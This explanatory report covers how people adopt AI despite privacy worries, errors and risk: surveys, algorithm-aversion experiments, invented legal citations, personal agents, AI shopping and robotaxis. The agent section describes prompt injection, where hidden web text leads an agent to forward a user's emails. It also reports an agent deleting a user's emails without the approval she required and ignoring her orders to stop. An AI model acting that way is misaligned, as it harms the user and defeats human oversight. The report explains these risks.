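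About a third of Europeans had used AI tools, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. The 7 percent of non-users who cite privacy worries are therefore between 4 and 5 percent of the population. If all of them started using AI, use would rise from about 33 percent to 37 or 38 percent. Similarly, about 8 percent of businesses say that worries about data protection and privacy keep them from using AI (Euronews, 2026).

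Privacy appears far more important in Spain, though many of the people who worry about it may also see no need for AI. INE, the national statistics institute, reports that 43.8 percent of people who had not recently used generative AI were concerned about privacy, security or protection. Respondents could give several reasons, and 67.1 percent said they had no need for it. At most 33 percent can therefore have been concerned about privacy without also saying they had no need for AI, and the true share may be much lower.

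The Spanish figures suggest that asking people for one main reason can hide some of the effect of privacy worries. Suppose a chatbot is worth $3 a month to a retired teacher, but she would want $4 a month to accept exposing her data to it. She might truthfully say that she does not need it, because a more useful product would persuade her, but removing the privacy problem would persuade her too. Neither survey can show how many people are in her position, but there could be many among those who see only a small benefit in AI.

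*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a survey in Italy, divides non-users into two groups. About 40 percent did not know about chatbots or could not use them, and about 60 percent had chosen not to use them or saw no benefit. Both groups wanted guarantees of privacy and reliability before they would start, but 32 percent of those who had decided against chatbots had no interest in ever using them. Among those who lacked knowledge, the most common condition was help with understanding and using chatbots, which 70 percent wanted, so a privacy guarantee alone would probably not persuade many of them to start.

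### What users withhold

Many people discuss private matters with chatbots. Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82 percent considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47 percent had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35 percent their finances and 13 percent legal matters. On average, respondents doubted that their conversations would stay private.

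People with strong privacy concerns sometimes use AI anyway, even for legally risky subjects. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) is based on interviews with 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, half of them in states that restrict abortion. One person in Virginia, where abortion is legal, rated their privacy concern at nine out of ten but had still asked ChatGPT about abortion laws. All 18 said they used chatbots because it was easy and convenient. The interviews excluded anyone who had avoided chatbots entirely because of worry, so they don't show that concern has no effect.

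For some subjects, a chatbot may feel more private than a person. A student in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) had told ChatGPT about fears that would be hard to share with a close friend. Exposure to a company may bother her less than telling someone who might judge her. This fits Zou's finding that users most want to keep other people out of their conversations.

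A chatbot's manner can also lead people to disclose more. Almost everyone interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and some described grief or trauma. Most did nothing to protect their privacy. A few only typed, because they thought it was easier to get carried away and reveal too much when speaking.

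Other users avoid using AI for certain tasks. Zou asked people why they declined to use AI for particular tasks, and concern about data was the leading reason only for personal advice. The leading reason for avoiding AI for companionship was distrust, while for creative work it was that people preferred to do it themselves, and for information, coding and work it was cost. Privacy therefore seems to be a minor obstacle to most tasks people use AI for, and a larger one when they would have to describe their own lives.

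Privacy worries may also reduce how often people use AI at work. Nirschl and colleagues surveyed 224 European workers who used ChatGPT for their jobs, apparently in early 2024. Those with greater privacy concerns used it less often and for fewer purposes, especially in organisations with no policy on generative AI, where employees have to decide for themselves what is safe to type. But the survey measured concern and use at the same time, so it can't rule out that people who rarely use ChatGPT worry more because they are less familiar with it.

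Users are more reluctant to give a chatbot access to all their data than to share details in a conversation. Tran and colleagues asked people whether they would let a chatbot see their search history, emails or device in exchange for more personalised answers or a premium subscription worth $200 a month. On average, they were unwilling to share any of these, even for the subscription. Users choose what to reveal when they type a question about a rash, but connecting an inbox exposes years of messages, many of them written by other people. Agents often need this kind of access, so privacy worries could limit their use more than they have limited the use of chatbots. However, refusing is easy in a survey, and people may agree more readily when an app asks for permission halfway through a task they want to finish.

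## How many mistakes will users put up with?

Users put up with frequent mistakes when the mistakes are harmless or easy to spot. In a 2026 survey of software developers, 48 percent said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, while only 7 percent trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. Many people who distrust AI use it anyway, so distrust seems to limit what they use it for more than whether they use it at all. Some users skip worthwhile checks because they underestimate how often AI is wrong or because the mistakes harm somebody else.

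### The cost of checking

Suppose an AI tool saves an office worker $20 of time per task and gets 5 percent of tasks wrong. She can use the output as it is, or spend $5 worth of time checking it. If she finds a mistake, she has to redo the task herself, which cancels the $20 saving. Her average gain per task is

Without checking: s − eL

With checking: (1 − e)s − c

Here s is the saving, e is the error rate, L is the loss from an error she doesn't catch, and c is the cost of checking. The table shows the results for two kinds of task.

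| | An uncaught error costs $50 | An uncaught error costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Use without checking | $17.50 | −$80 |
| Use with a $5 check | $14 | $14 |
| Use with a $20 check | −$1 | −$1 |

If a check costs $5, she should check the tool's work whenever an uncaught error would cost more than $120. If a check costs $19 or more, it uses up everything the tool saves, so she should do the $2,000 task herself. She should still use the tool without checking for the $50 task.

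On high-stakes tasks, a more accurate tool helps her little because she still has to check every answer. Cutting the error rate from 5 percent to 1 percent adds 80 cents to her gain from checked use, while halving the cost of the check adds $2.50. She can safely stop checking the $2,000 task only when the error rate falls to about 1 in 400. For such work, a tool whose answers are easy to verify may therefore attract more users than one that is somewhat more accurate.

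The figures in the table also depend on her catching every error. If she misses one in five, using the tool and checking its output on the $2,000 task loses about $6 on average instead of gaining $14.

Even a very unreliable tool can be worth using if its output is cheap to check. OpenAI's agents succeeded 46 percent of the time on some research tasks. If each success saves $200 of a researcher's time and checking each attempt costs $20, a tool with that success rate saves an average of $72 per attempt, before the cost of the AI itself.

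Developers' answers about trust fit this account. The *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, asked roughly 14,300 people how much they trusted AI output in their work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
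| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |

Four in five chose one of the first three answers, in which trust depends on the stakes or the ease of checking. Their use of AI follows a similar pattern. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 percent of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well and 61 percent to find bugs, but only 20 percent use it to release, run or repair live systems. A developer can test new code before anyone depends on it, while a mistake in a live system may affect customers at once. Some of the gap probably has other causes, since many developers do not run live systems, and others may not be allowed to use AI on them.

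Developers also use other sources alongside AI. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) found in an early 2026 poll that only 1 percent used AI alone, while 58 percent used it together with technical documentation. In the main survey, 93 percent considered it at least somewhat important that AI names its sources. Users who open a linked source can check an answer more easily.

### How people react to a machine's mistakes

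The calculation treats a machine's mistake like any other loss, but people may judge machines more harshly than they judge themselves. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five studies with nearly 2,400 participants. The algorithms were statistical forecasting formulas, not chatbots.

In the first study, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how real students had ranked among their classmates. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

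The model's forecasts were more accurate than the participants' in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90 to 97 percent larger when they ranked American states by air passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even though the model had been more accurate than most of those who saw both sets of forecasts. This also happened when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in their own judgment can't be the whole explanation.

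Part of the reaction was disappointment. Before seeing any results, people in one of the studies expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six right. Those who had seen its forecasts lowered their estimate to about 15, still far too high. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake, and the participants' confidence ratings support this. However, people who had seen their own results lowered their expectations of themselves by a similar proportion, from about 17 states to 8.

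The effect was also smaller in some groups than the word "aversion" suggests. In the largest study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55 percent of those who had seen its forecasts still chose it, compared with 63 percent of those who had not. The money at stake was small too. In the first study, people would have earned an average of only 40 cents more by using the model's forecasts instead of their own.

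Before people see a machine make mistakes, they often prefer its advice to other people's. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them revise their guess. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people (a "weight on advice" of 0.45 and 0.30).

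The preference also appeared when participants predicted song popularity (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). In another experiment, which reused the air passenger task, 88 percent of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66 percent chose it over their own.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Many newcomers to AI may not have seen it fail either. If so, the first serious mistake they see could lead some of them to stop using it, and figures for people who have tried a product would overstate how many will keep using it.

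Experts may also be harder to persuade. Logg and colleagues compared 70 professionals in US national security with about 300 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Experts gain less from advice on subjects they know well, but these professionals lost accuracy by discounting it.

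### Letting users correct the output

Giving people a little control over an imperfect algorithm's predictions makes them much more willing to use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) first describes a study in which 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. The participants knew that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between using the model unchanged and not using it, while others could adjust its predictions within limits.

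| What people could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% |
| Replace 10 of its 20 predictions | 73% |
| Adjust every prediction by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

The people who could adjust every prediction changed them by less than five percentiles on average, which was less than they were allowed to. In a later study, tightening the limit on adjustments didn't change how many people chose the model. In another, people who could make changes were less likely to lose confidence in the model after it made a mistake.

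With most chatbots, a user can delete a bad paragraph, ask for another answer or keep only the useful half of a program. This control may help explain why so many people keep using chatbots after seeing them make mistakes. This explanation may not apply to systems that act before the user can review their actions.

Chatbots' mistakes can also be harder to see than the forecasting models' mistakes. In the 2015 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's practice forecasts also saw the true results, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tenancy law may never learn that the answer was wrong. In a 2025 paper, Mark Steyvers and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

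Users can also misjudge how much time a tool saves. In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may no longer apply. The trial still shows that even skilled users can fail to notice how much time they spend correcting AI's work and waiting for it.

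### Distrust among people who use AI

Software developers' use of AI tools has grown even as their trust in them has fallen, which suggests that distrust doesn't stop people from using AI. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that the share who trusted AI's accuracy fell from 43 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025.

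ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that in 2025, 66 percent of the developers encountered answers that were almost right, and 45 percent found that debugging AI's code took more time. Yet 47 percent used AI tools daily. Greater experience may have made existing users more aware of errors, as in the forecasting experiments, without making them stop. The newer users may also have been more sceptical from the start.

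Stack Overflow's figures for trust in AI in 2025 and 2026 are not comparable because the survey question changed. Reported trust rose from 31 percent to more than 87 percent, but the new question let people say that they trusted AI under certain conditions, and the 87 percent includes those who trusted it only for low-risk tasks. A developer who expressed distrust in 2025 could easily have chosen a conditional answer in 2026 without changing their mind. The share with a favourable view of AI tools rose only from 60 to 62 percent.

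Our World in Data warns that the survey is not a random sample, because frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see it. Developers who now ask a chatbot all their questions have less reason to visit the site, so the survey may overstate how much developers distrust AI.

Some people also use AI tools they distrust in work where mistakes can be very expensive. Solidity is a programming language for blockchain contracts, which can transfer money automatically. In a 2025 survey by Solidity, 88 percent of respondents used AI tools at least monthly and 45 percent distrusted the output, so at least 33 percent did both.

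The general public is similarly cautious. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) surveyed 1,090 American adults in November 2025, and only 5 percent had a lot of trust in information from AI. Another 45 percent had some trust, 31 percent had not much and 19 percent had none. Since 21 percent used AI daily in their personal lives, roughly three-quarters or more of these daily users must have used it without trusting it a lot.

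| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Some or a lot of trust | Not much or no trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 20% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 26% |
| Occasional | 26% | 56% | 47% |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 80% |

With the columns combined, about a third of users had little or no trust in AI's information. But distrust was much more common among people who never used AI, at 80 percent. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other. People who distrust AI may avoid it, and people who avoid it have few chances to learn where it is reliable. Some non-users may also have had no need for AI and formed a low opinion of it from the news.

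Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans who did not use chatbots about possible reasons, and most said that inaccuracy was at least part of the reason. Lack of interest was the most common major reason, at 60 percent, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. As with the Spanish figures on privacy, people could give several reasons, so the survey can't show how many would start using chatbots if chatbots became more accurate.

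The same survey found that 42 percent of chatbot users, or 20 percent of all adults, got medical advice from chatbots. People may still avoid AI when the stakes are high, because the survey did not separate questions about a mild cold from questions about whether to stop taking a drug. Seeing a doctor can also be expensive or slow. If a chatbot saves someone a $150 appointment, she may accept a risk that she would not take to save five minutes. She may also use it to decide whether to see a doctor, who would then check its advice.

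Workers often don't check AI output at all. In a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, published by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in 2025, 66 percent of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56 percent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Skipping the check is sensible for a low-stakes task, so the first figure alone is not evidence of carelessness. The second suggests that many people misjudged which tasks were safe to leave unchecked, although the survey did not measure whether those mistakes outweighed what AI had saved.

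### Invented citations in court

Court filings are a good test of whether high stakes make people careful. Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, and a lawyer who cites one risks a fine, professional discipline and public embarrassment. Checking is fairly easy, because a lawyer can look up each case in a legal database.

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing in Mata v. Avianca that cited nonexistent decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT answered yes, but asking it was not a reliable way to catch the error.

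The case received worldwide attention, but people kept filing invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings, had recorded more than 500 by November 2025. By then he was adding several a day, up from a few a week at the start of the year.

The count misses invented citations that neither the judge nor the other side noticed, or that a court dealt with informally. Many of the people in it were representing themselves. They have no professional reputation to lose and may have no access to a legal database, which would make checking harder. The count also doesn't measure what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented cases. American courts alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year, so most lawyers who use AI may be checking its citations carefully. The increase could come from wider use of AI or from judges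 looking harder for false citations, even if the average user has become more careful.

The lawyers' cases, though, are hard to explain as a calculated risk. Suppose checking 20 citations takes a lawyer 40 minutes, which costs $200 at $300 an hour. With a $5,000 fine, the check pays for itself if the chance of being caught with an invented case is above 4 percent, and damage to the lawyer's reputation makes the real threshold much lower. A lawyer who skips the check probably believes the risk is close to zero or is too rushed to think about it. Heavier fines would have little effect on a lawyer who doesn't expect to find a mistake.

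### Tolerated, unnoticed or paid for by others

People may keep using AI despite its errors because they accept the errors, they don't notice them, or other people bear the consequences. The office worker's $2,000 task shows how different these situations are.

| Her situation | Gain she expects without checking | Gain she expects with checking | What she does | Actual result, counting everyone's losses |
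|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the error rate and bears the whole loss | −$80 | $14 | Checks | $14 |
| She thinks the error rate is 1 in 500 | $16 | $15 | Does not check | −$80 |
| She bears only 5 percent of the loss | $15 | $14 | Does not check | −$80 |

In each case she uses the tool and would look like a satisfied user in a survey, but different events would change how she uses it. In the second case, she would start checking if she learned the true error rate. In the third, learning it would change nothing, but she would start checking if her employer or client made her bear more than about 6 percent of the loss.

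Developers come closest to knowingly accepting errors. They often see AI make mistakes and complain about them, but still use it daily, mostly for work they can test. Users are more likely to miss errors in answers to health questions, because many minor illnesses go away whatever a chatbot recommends, and a user may credit the advice for the recovery.

In many jobs, people other than the user bear at least some of the consequences of AI's mistakes. If an employee sends a report with a false figure, her manager may have to find it, and her employer may be liable if nobody does. A client can lose time or money because a lawyer used a citation that AI invented. Even careful users can leave some of the checking to others. According to ADTmag, 75 percent of developers would ask another person for help when they did not trust AI's answer. Asking for help makes AI less work for the user, but a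 colleague who may not use it at all then spends time on its mistakes.

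## When will people let AI act for them?

More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, in its first six weeks, but only a minority seem to use it every week. People are much happier to let AI compare prices than to let it pay, though they become more willing to let it pay when their possible losses are limited. The risk is most serious in a robotaxi, where a mistake could injure or kill the passenger. Even so, the limited number of cars and restrictions on where they may operate have held back robotaxi use more than fear has.

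### Why acting is riskier than answering

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until someone relies on it, but an agent carries out tasks with little supervision, so it can do harm before its user notices a mistake. If it books a flight for the wrong day, the user has to persuade the airline to refund the ticket, and if it sends an email with an error, the user can't take it back.

Agents also need access to people's accounts. Muse and OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can reach emails, logins and calendar events, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026). Each account a user connects makes the agent more useful but also increases the harm a single mistake can do, so the people who would benefit most from an agent often face the greatest risk.

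Another risk is that an agent may obey instructions that strangers hide in the web pages and messages it reads, such as an instruction to forward the user's emails. Language models do not reliably distinguish text they should only read from instructions they should follow. Security researchers call such attacks prompt injection, and OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Unlike an ordinary error, an attack is intended to cause a large loss. An agent that has run 500 errands without trouble may not have encountered an attack yet, so a good record is weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a chatbot that only answers questions.

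### How much people use personal agents

Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes how users give it tasks in a chat and it carries them out on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports more than 10 million accounts.

Some of those people were probably just curious. Meta spent an estimated 39 percent of its advertising budget on Muse in the first weeks of October, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* show that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, while more than 4 million used it in some way. The data date from a few weeks after the launch, when Muse may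 have had fewer than 10 million accounts, so well over a third of account holders could have been using it weekly.

Estimates of Muse's daily use differ widely. ClawBeat's *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1* (2026) put it at 642,000 people on American phones within 12 days. *Muse DAU涨不动了*, by 卓哥投研笔记, relays a Chinese broker's estimate of 2.5 to 3 million across phones and the web, with no growth after late September. The broker's figure looks too high next to The Information's weekly figures, because it would mean most people who used Muse in a given week used it every day. It also counts twice anyone who used both the app and the website.

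Retention is more encouraging for Meta. In the autumn, 30 percent of Americans who installed Muse were still using it seven days later, compared with an average of 19 percent for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, according to 男子ハック's *MetaのAIアプリ「Muse」、米国1000万ダウンロードを40日で突破* (2026). By December 4, Muse's figure had reached 45 percent, slightly above Facebook's 43 percent (金融界, *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户*, 2026). Downloads had also roughly doubled from their early pace, to about 510,000 a day, so the plateau the broker described may not have lasted.

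These figures count people who open an app, so someone who uses Muse every day to look up recipes counts the same as someone who has given it a bank login. The figures do not measure how many users let Muse read their inbox or how much they let it spend.

Even data on permissions would be hard to interpret, because Meta encourages people to grant them. Zetik's *Meta's Muse Draws Privacy Criticism After 900,000 Downloads in 1 Week* (2026), which summarises a test by Wired, reports that Muse repeatedly pushed users to connect email, bank accounts and documents. Meta also trains its models on people's use of Muse unless they opt out. According to ClawBeat, people had to provide a payment card to sign up for the free version. A card on file makes a later purchase easier, but it doesn't mean the user has decided to let the agent buy anything.

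There is less evidence on Dots because OpenAI restricted who could have them. Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. They were available only on OpenAI's $100 plan until December 2, 2026, when OpenAI extended them to the $20 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). The delay had more to do with supply than with caution among customers. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, and a month before the change the head of ChatGPT's consumer business had said that wider access would require a breakthrough in efficiency (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*).

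SpaceX had similar trouble with its own agent, Grok Bot. It had 800,000 paid weekly users by early November, according to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026), but Elon Musk said it cost too much to run relative to revenue. He suggested that the company was giving it less computing power, so users reached their limits sooner. These paying users are better evidence of demand for agents than free accounts are, though they too may use Grok Bot mostly for small tasks.

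OpenClaw shows how much risk enthusiasts will accept. This free, open-source agent runs on the user's own computer, where it can read files, run programs and send messages. More than 100,000 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing website GitHub by the end of January 2026, days after it became widely known. Security companies soon warned about it, and researchers found hundreds of malicious add-ons in its public library. According to OpenClaw's own documentation, no setup was perfectly secure.

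Bookmarking OpenClaw is free, but its users usually pay for the AI models it runs on, and by the spring it accounted for some of the heaviest token use on the marketplace OpenRouter. This suggests that many people kept using it after the warnings, although a small number of heavy users could account for most of the tokens. Some users limited the risk by running it on a spare computer, which protects the files on their main machine but not any email account they connect.

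### Letting AI shop and pay

In surveys about AI that buys things, acceptance ranges from 10 to 69 percent, depending largely on the question. YouGov found that 65 percent of Americans were comfortable with AI comparing prices, but only 14 percent were comfortable with it acting on their behalf. In a separate survey with Visa, YouGov found that 48 percent of Gen Z and millennials were at least somewhat likely to let AI buy things for them.

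*Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a survey of 2,065 American consumers, 72 percent of whom had used an AI assistant. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) reports the lowest figure for unsupervised buying, while ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports the highest, from a survey by the marketing agency Croud.

| Source | What people said | Share |
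|---|---|---|
| Hale | They already trust agents to complete transactions without their approval | 10% |
| YouGov | They are comfortable with AI acting for them in shopping | 14% |
| Bacudo | They trust generative AI to handle payments | 23% |
| YouGov, with Visa | They are likely to let AI buy for them (baby boomers) | 33% |
| YouGov, with Visa | The same (Gen Z and millennials) | 48% |
| Bacudo | They would trust Visa to manage payments by agents | 61% |
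| ConsumerAffairs | They are open to AI buying something without approval of that purchase | 69% |

The highest and lowest figures are compatible, because someone who would let AI reorder washing powder but nothing else could truthfully answer yes in Croud's survey and no in most of the others. Croud found the most trust for routine purchases, which are cheap and which the buyer has made before. WrittenlyHub's *77% Users Use AI To Shop But Won't Let It Spend* reports that when Exploding Topics asked more than 1,000 people how much they would let an agent spend on its own, the most common answer was nothing.

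Some of the answers also deserve little weight. According to a report from the consultancy Accenture, which Hale describes, 74 percent of people trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend. It's hard to believe that many of them meant it, given how few would let an agent complete a purchase. Visa and Croud also have a commercial interest in AI shopping.

Records of real purchases would be better evidence of when people let AI act for them, but few exist. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reports that shops cannot link visits by AI agents to sales. A person may ask an agent to compare products and then buy from a website the agent didn't visit, so neither shop has a record of both the agent's visit and the sale.

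The best evidence so far comes from a simpler product, a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI launched in September 2025 to let Americans buy some items without leaving the chat. Walmart told Wired in March 2026 that people bought items sold this way at about a third of the rate of items that required clicking through to Walmart's own site. OpenAI scaled back the feature that month and left payment to retailers. Shoppers still placed each order themselves, so fear of an agent spending freely can't explain the weak sales. Many may have preferred a familiar checkout, where they could add other items to the same order. But if people hesitate even to pay inside a chatbot, fewer will let an agent pay without asking.

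Shops limit agents too. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks agents from other companies, and ClawBeat says Amazon blocked Muse, citing data security. A Muse user who would gladly let it do her Amazon shopping therefore can't, and purchase data won't show that she was willing.

### Approval prompts, limits and refunds

Users can keep some control over an agent by approving its actions, limiting its spending or relying on refunds. Suppose an agent saves its user $3 worth of time on each order. In one order in 50 it buys the wrong item, which costs her $30. In one in 1,000 it follows a scammer's hidden instruction and spends $4,000. The average loss per order is 60 cents from wrong items and $4 from scams, so without protection the agent costs her more than it saves.

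| Protection | Average loss per order | Cost of her attention | Net gain per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.60 | – | −$1.60 |
| Refunds for wrong items, after $5 worth of effort | $4.10 | – | −$1.10 |
| A spending limit of $200 an order | $0.80 | – | $2.20 |
| The same limit, with refunds | $0.30 | – | $2.70 |
| Prompts that she reads, catching 90% of problems | $0.46 | $0.50 | $2.04 |
| Prompts that she approves without reading | $4.60 | $0.05 | −$1.65 |

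The spending limit accounts for most of the reduction in risk because most of the risk comes from rare, large losses. It also protects the user when she isn't paying attention. For an agent that only buys groceries, a limit could therefore increase adoption more than fewer mistakes would. Even an agent that never chose the wrong item would lose her an average of $4 an order to scams, more than the $3 it saves.

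Refunds can do as much if they cover fraud. American federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. If that limit applied to the scam, her average loss would fall to 65 cents and her gain would rise to $2.35. But she gave the agent access to her card, so the bank might argue that she authorised the purchase. Uncertainty about who would pay may partly explain why 61 percent of people in Visa's survey would trust Visa to manage an agent's payments, while only 23 percent trusted generative AI to make them. People know from experience that card companies reverse charges. Visa's name may also have been more familiar than "generative AI".

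None of these protections helps much with an embarrassing email or a leaked document. Messages have no equivalent of a spending limit, so users have to rely on approval prompts, which work only if people read them and the agent waits for an answer.

Anthropic has published the most useful data on whether people read approval prompts. In March 2026, it reported that users of Claude Code, its agent for writing software, approved 93 percent of the prompts they saw. Anthropic saw this as a sign that people stop paying close attention, though approving that many could also be sensible if that share of the actions was harmless.

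An earlier Anthropic report, from February, found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was above 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Programmers can do this because they can usually restore an earlier version of their code. People can't take back a sent email, so Claude Code's users are probably a poor guide to how much freedom people would give an agent in their inbox.

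An agent may also fail to ask. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It had followed similar instructions on a small test inbox, but on her real one it began deleting messages. It ignored her orders to stop until she ran to her computer and ended it. She thought the agent had lost the instruction when it condensed a long record of its work. A rule that exists only as text in a conversation can be lost this way. For important actions, Muse instead shows approval cards outside the chat, according to ClawBeat, which should make them harder to bypass.

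Demand for such controls is strong among the people most interested in agents. In the YouGov survey with Visa, majorities of those likely to use an AI shopper said they would use safeguards. The January 2026 survey of 2,299 Americans in PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* also found broad interest but firm limits around money. A fully autonomous agent may therefore attract fewer people than one with a small allowance that they can raise later.

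### Robotaxis

A passenger in a robotaxi can't review the car's decisions before it acts on them, and no refund makes up for a serious injury. If fear limited the adoption of any AI product, it would probably limit the adoption of robotaxis.

Surveys find that many people fear self-driving vehicles. AAA, the American motoring association, reported in early 2025 that 61 percent of US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and only 13 percent would trust one. More than half said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi.

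Yet people have taken every driverless ride that companies could easily supply. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, provided about 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, more than 400,000 in February 2026 and about 500,000 in late March. It aimed for a million a week by the end of 2026. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go passed 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

The survey and the ride numbers are consistent. The United States has nearly 240 million licensed drivers, so the 13 percent who would trust a self-driving car number about 31 million. Waymo provided around 15 million rides in all of 2025, or about half a ride for each of them. Those drivers alone could have filled the cars many times over, although most of them do not live where Waymo operates.

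The size of Waymo's fleet has limited its ridership more than passengers' willingness to ride. In the spring of 2025, Waymo had about 1,500 cars, which averaged 24 paid trips a day each. By the following winter it had roughly 2,500 cars, averaging about 23. If Waymo had been running out of willing passengers, trips per car should have fallen noticeably. In San Francisco, nearly 300,000 people had joined a waiting list before Waymo opened its service to everyone in June 2024.

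Governments also decide where the cars may go. Waymo could not charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until California's regulators agreed in August 2023, and it began carrying the public to and from the city's airport only in January 2026. In early 2026, New York still required a person behind the wheel, and Washington had no rules that would let Waymo carry passengers without one. Some of these restrictions may themselves reflect low tolerance, if politicians are responding to voters who dislike the cars, but they still stop willing passengers from riding.

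Fares are another way to check demand. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, collected tens of thousands of quotes in San Francisco during two periods.

| Average quoted fare in San Francisco | March–April 2025 | November 2025–January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |

In the spring of 2025, Waymo cost 31 percent more than Uber and still filled its cars, so its passengers were not accepting a risk in exchange for a lower fare. Some may have paid more for novelty, privacy or a smoother drive, or because they thought Waymo was safer. Waymo's own analysis of 127 million miles found about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had.

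By the winter, Waymo's price premium over Uber had shrunk to 13 percent, and a passenger who tipped a human driver 15 percent would have paid slightly more with Uber. Most of the change came from Uber's higher fares, and the later period included the holidays, so the smaller premium doesn't necessarily mean that Waymo had already served the people most eager to pay extra and needed lower prices to attract more. Waymo also has room to grow at ordinary prices, since Uber recorded about 3.5 billion trips and deliveries worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, or roughly 270 million a week.

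### What happened after accidents

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

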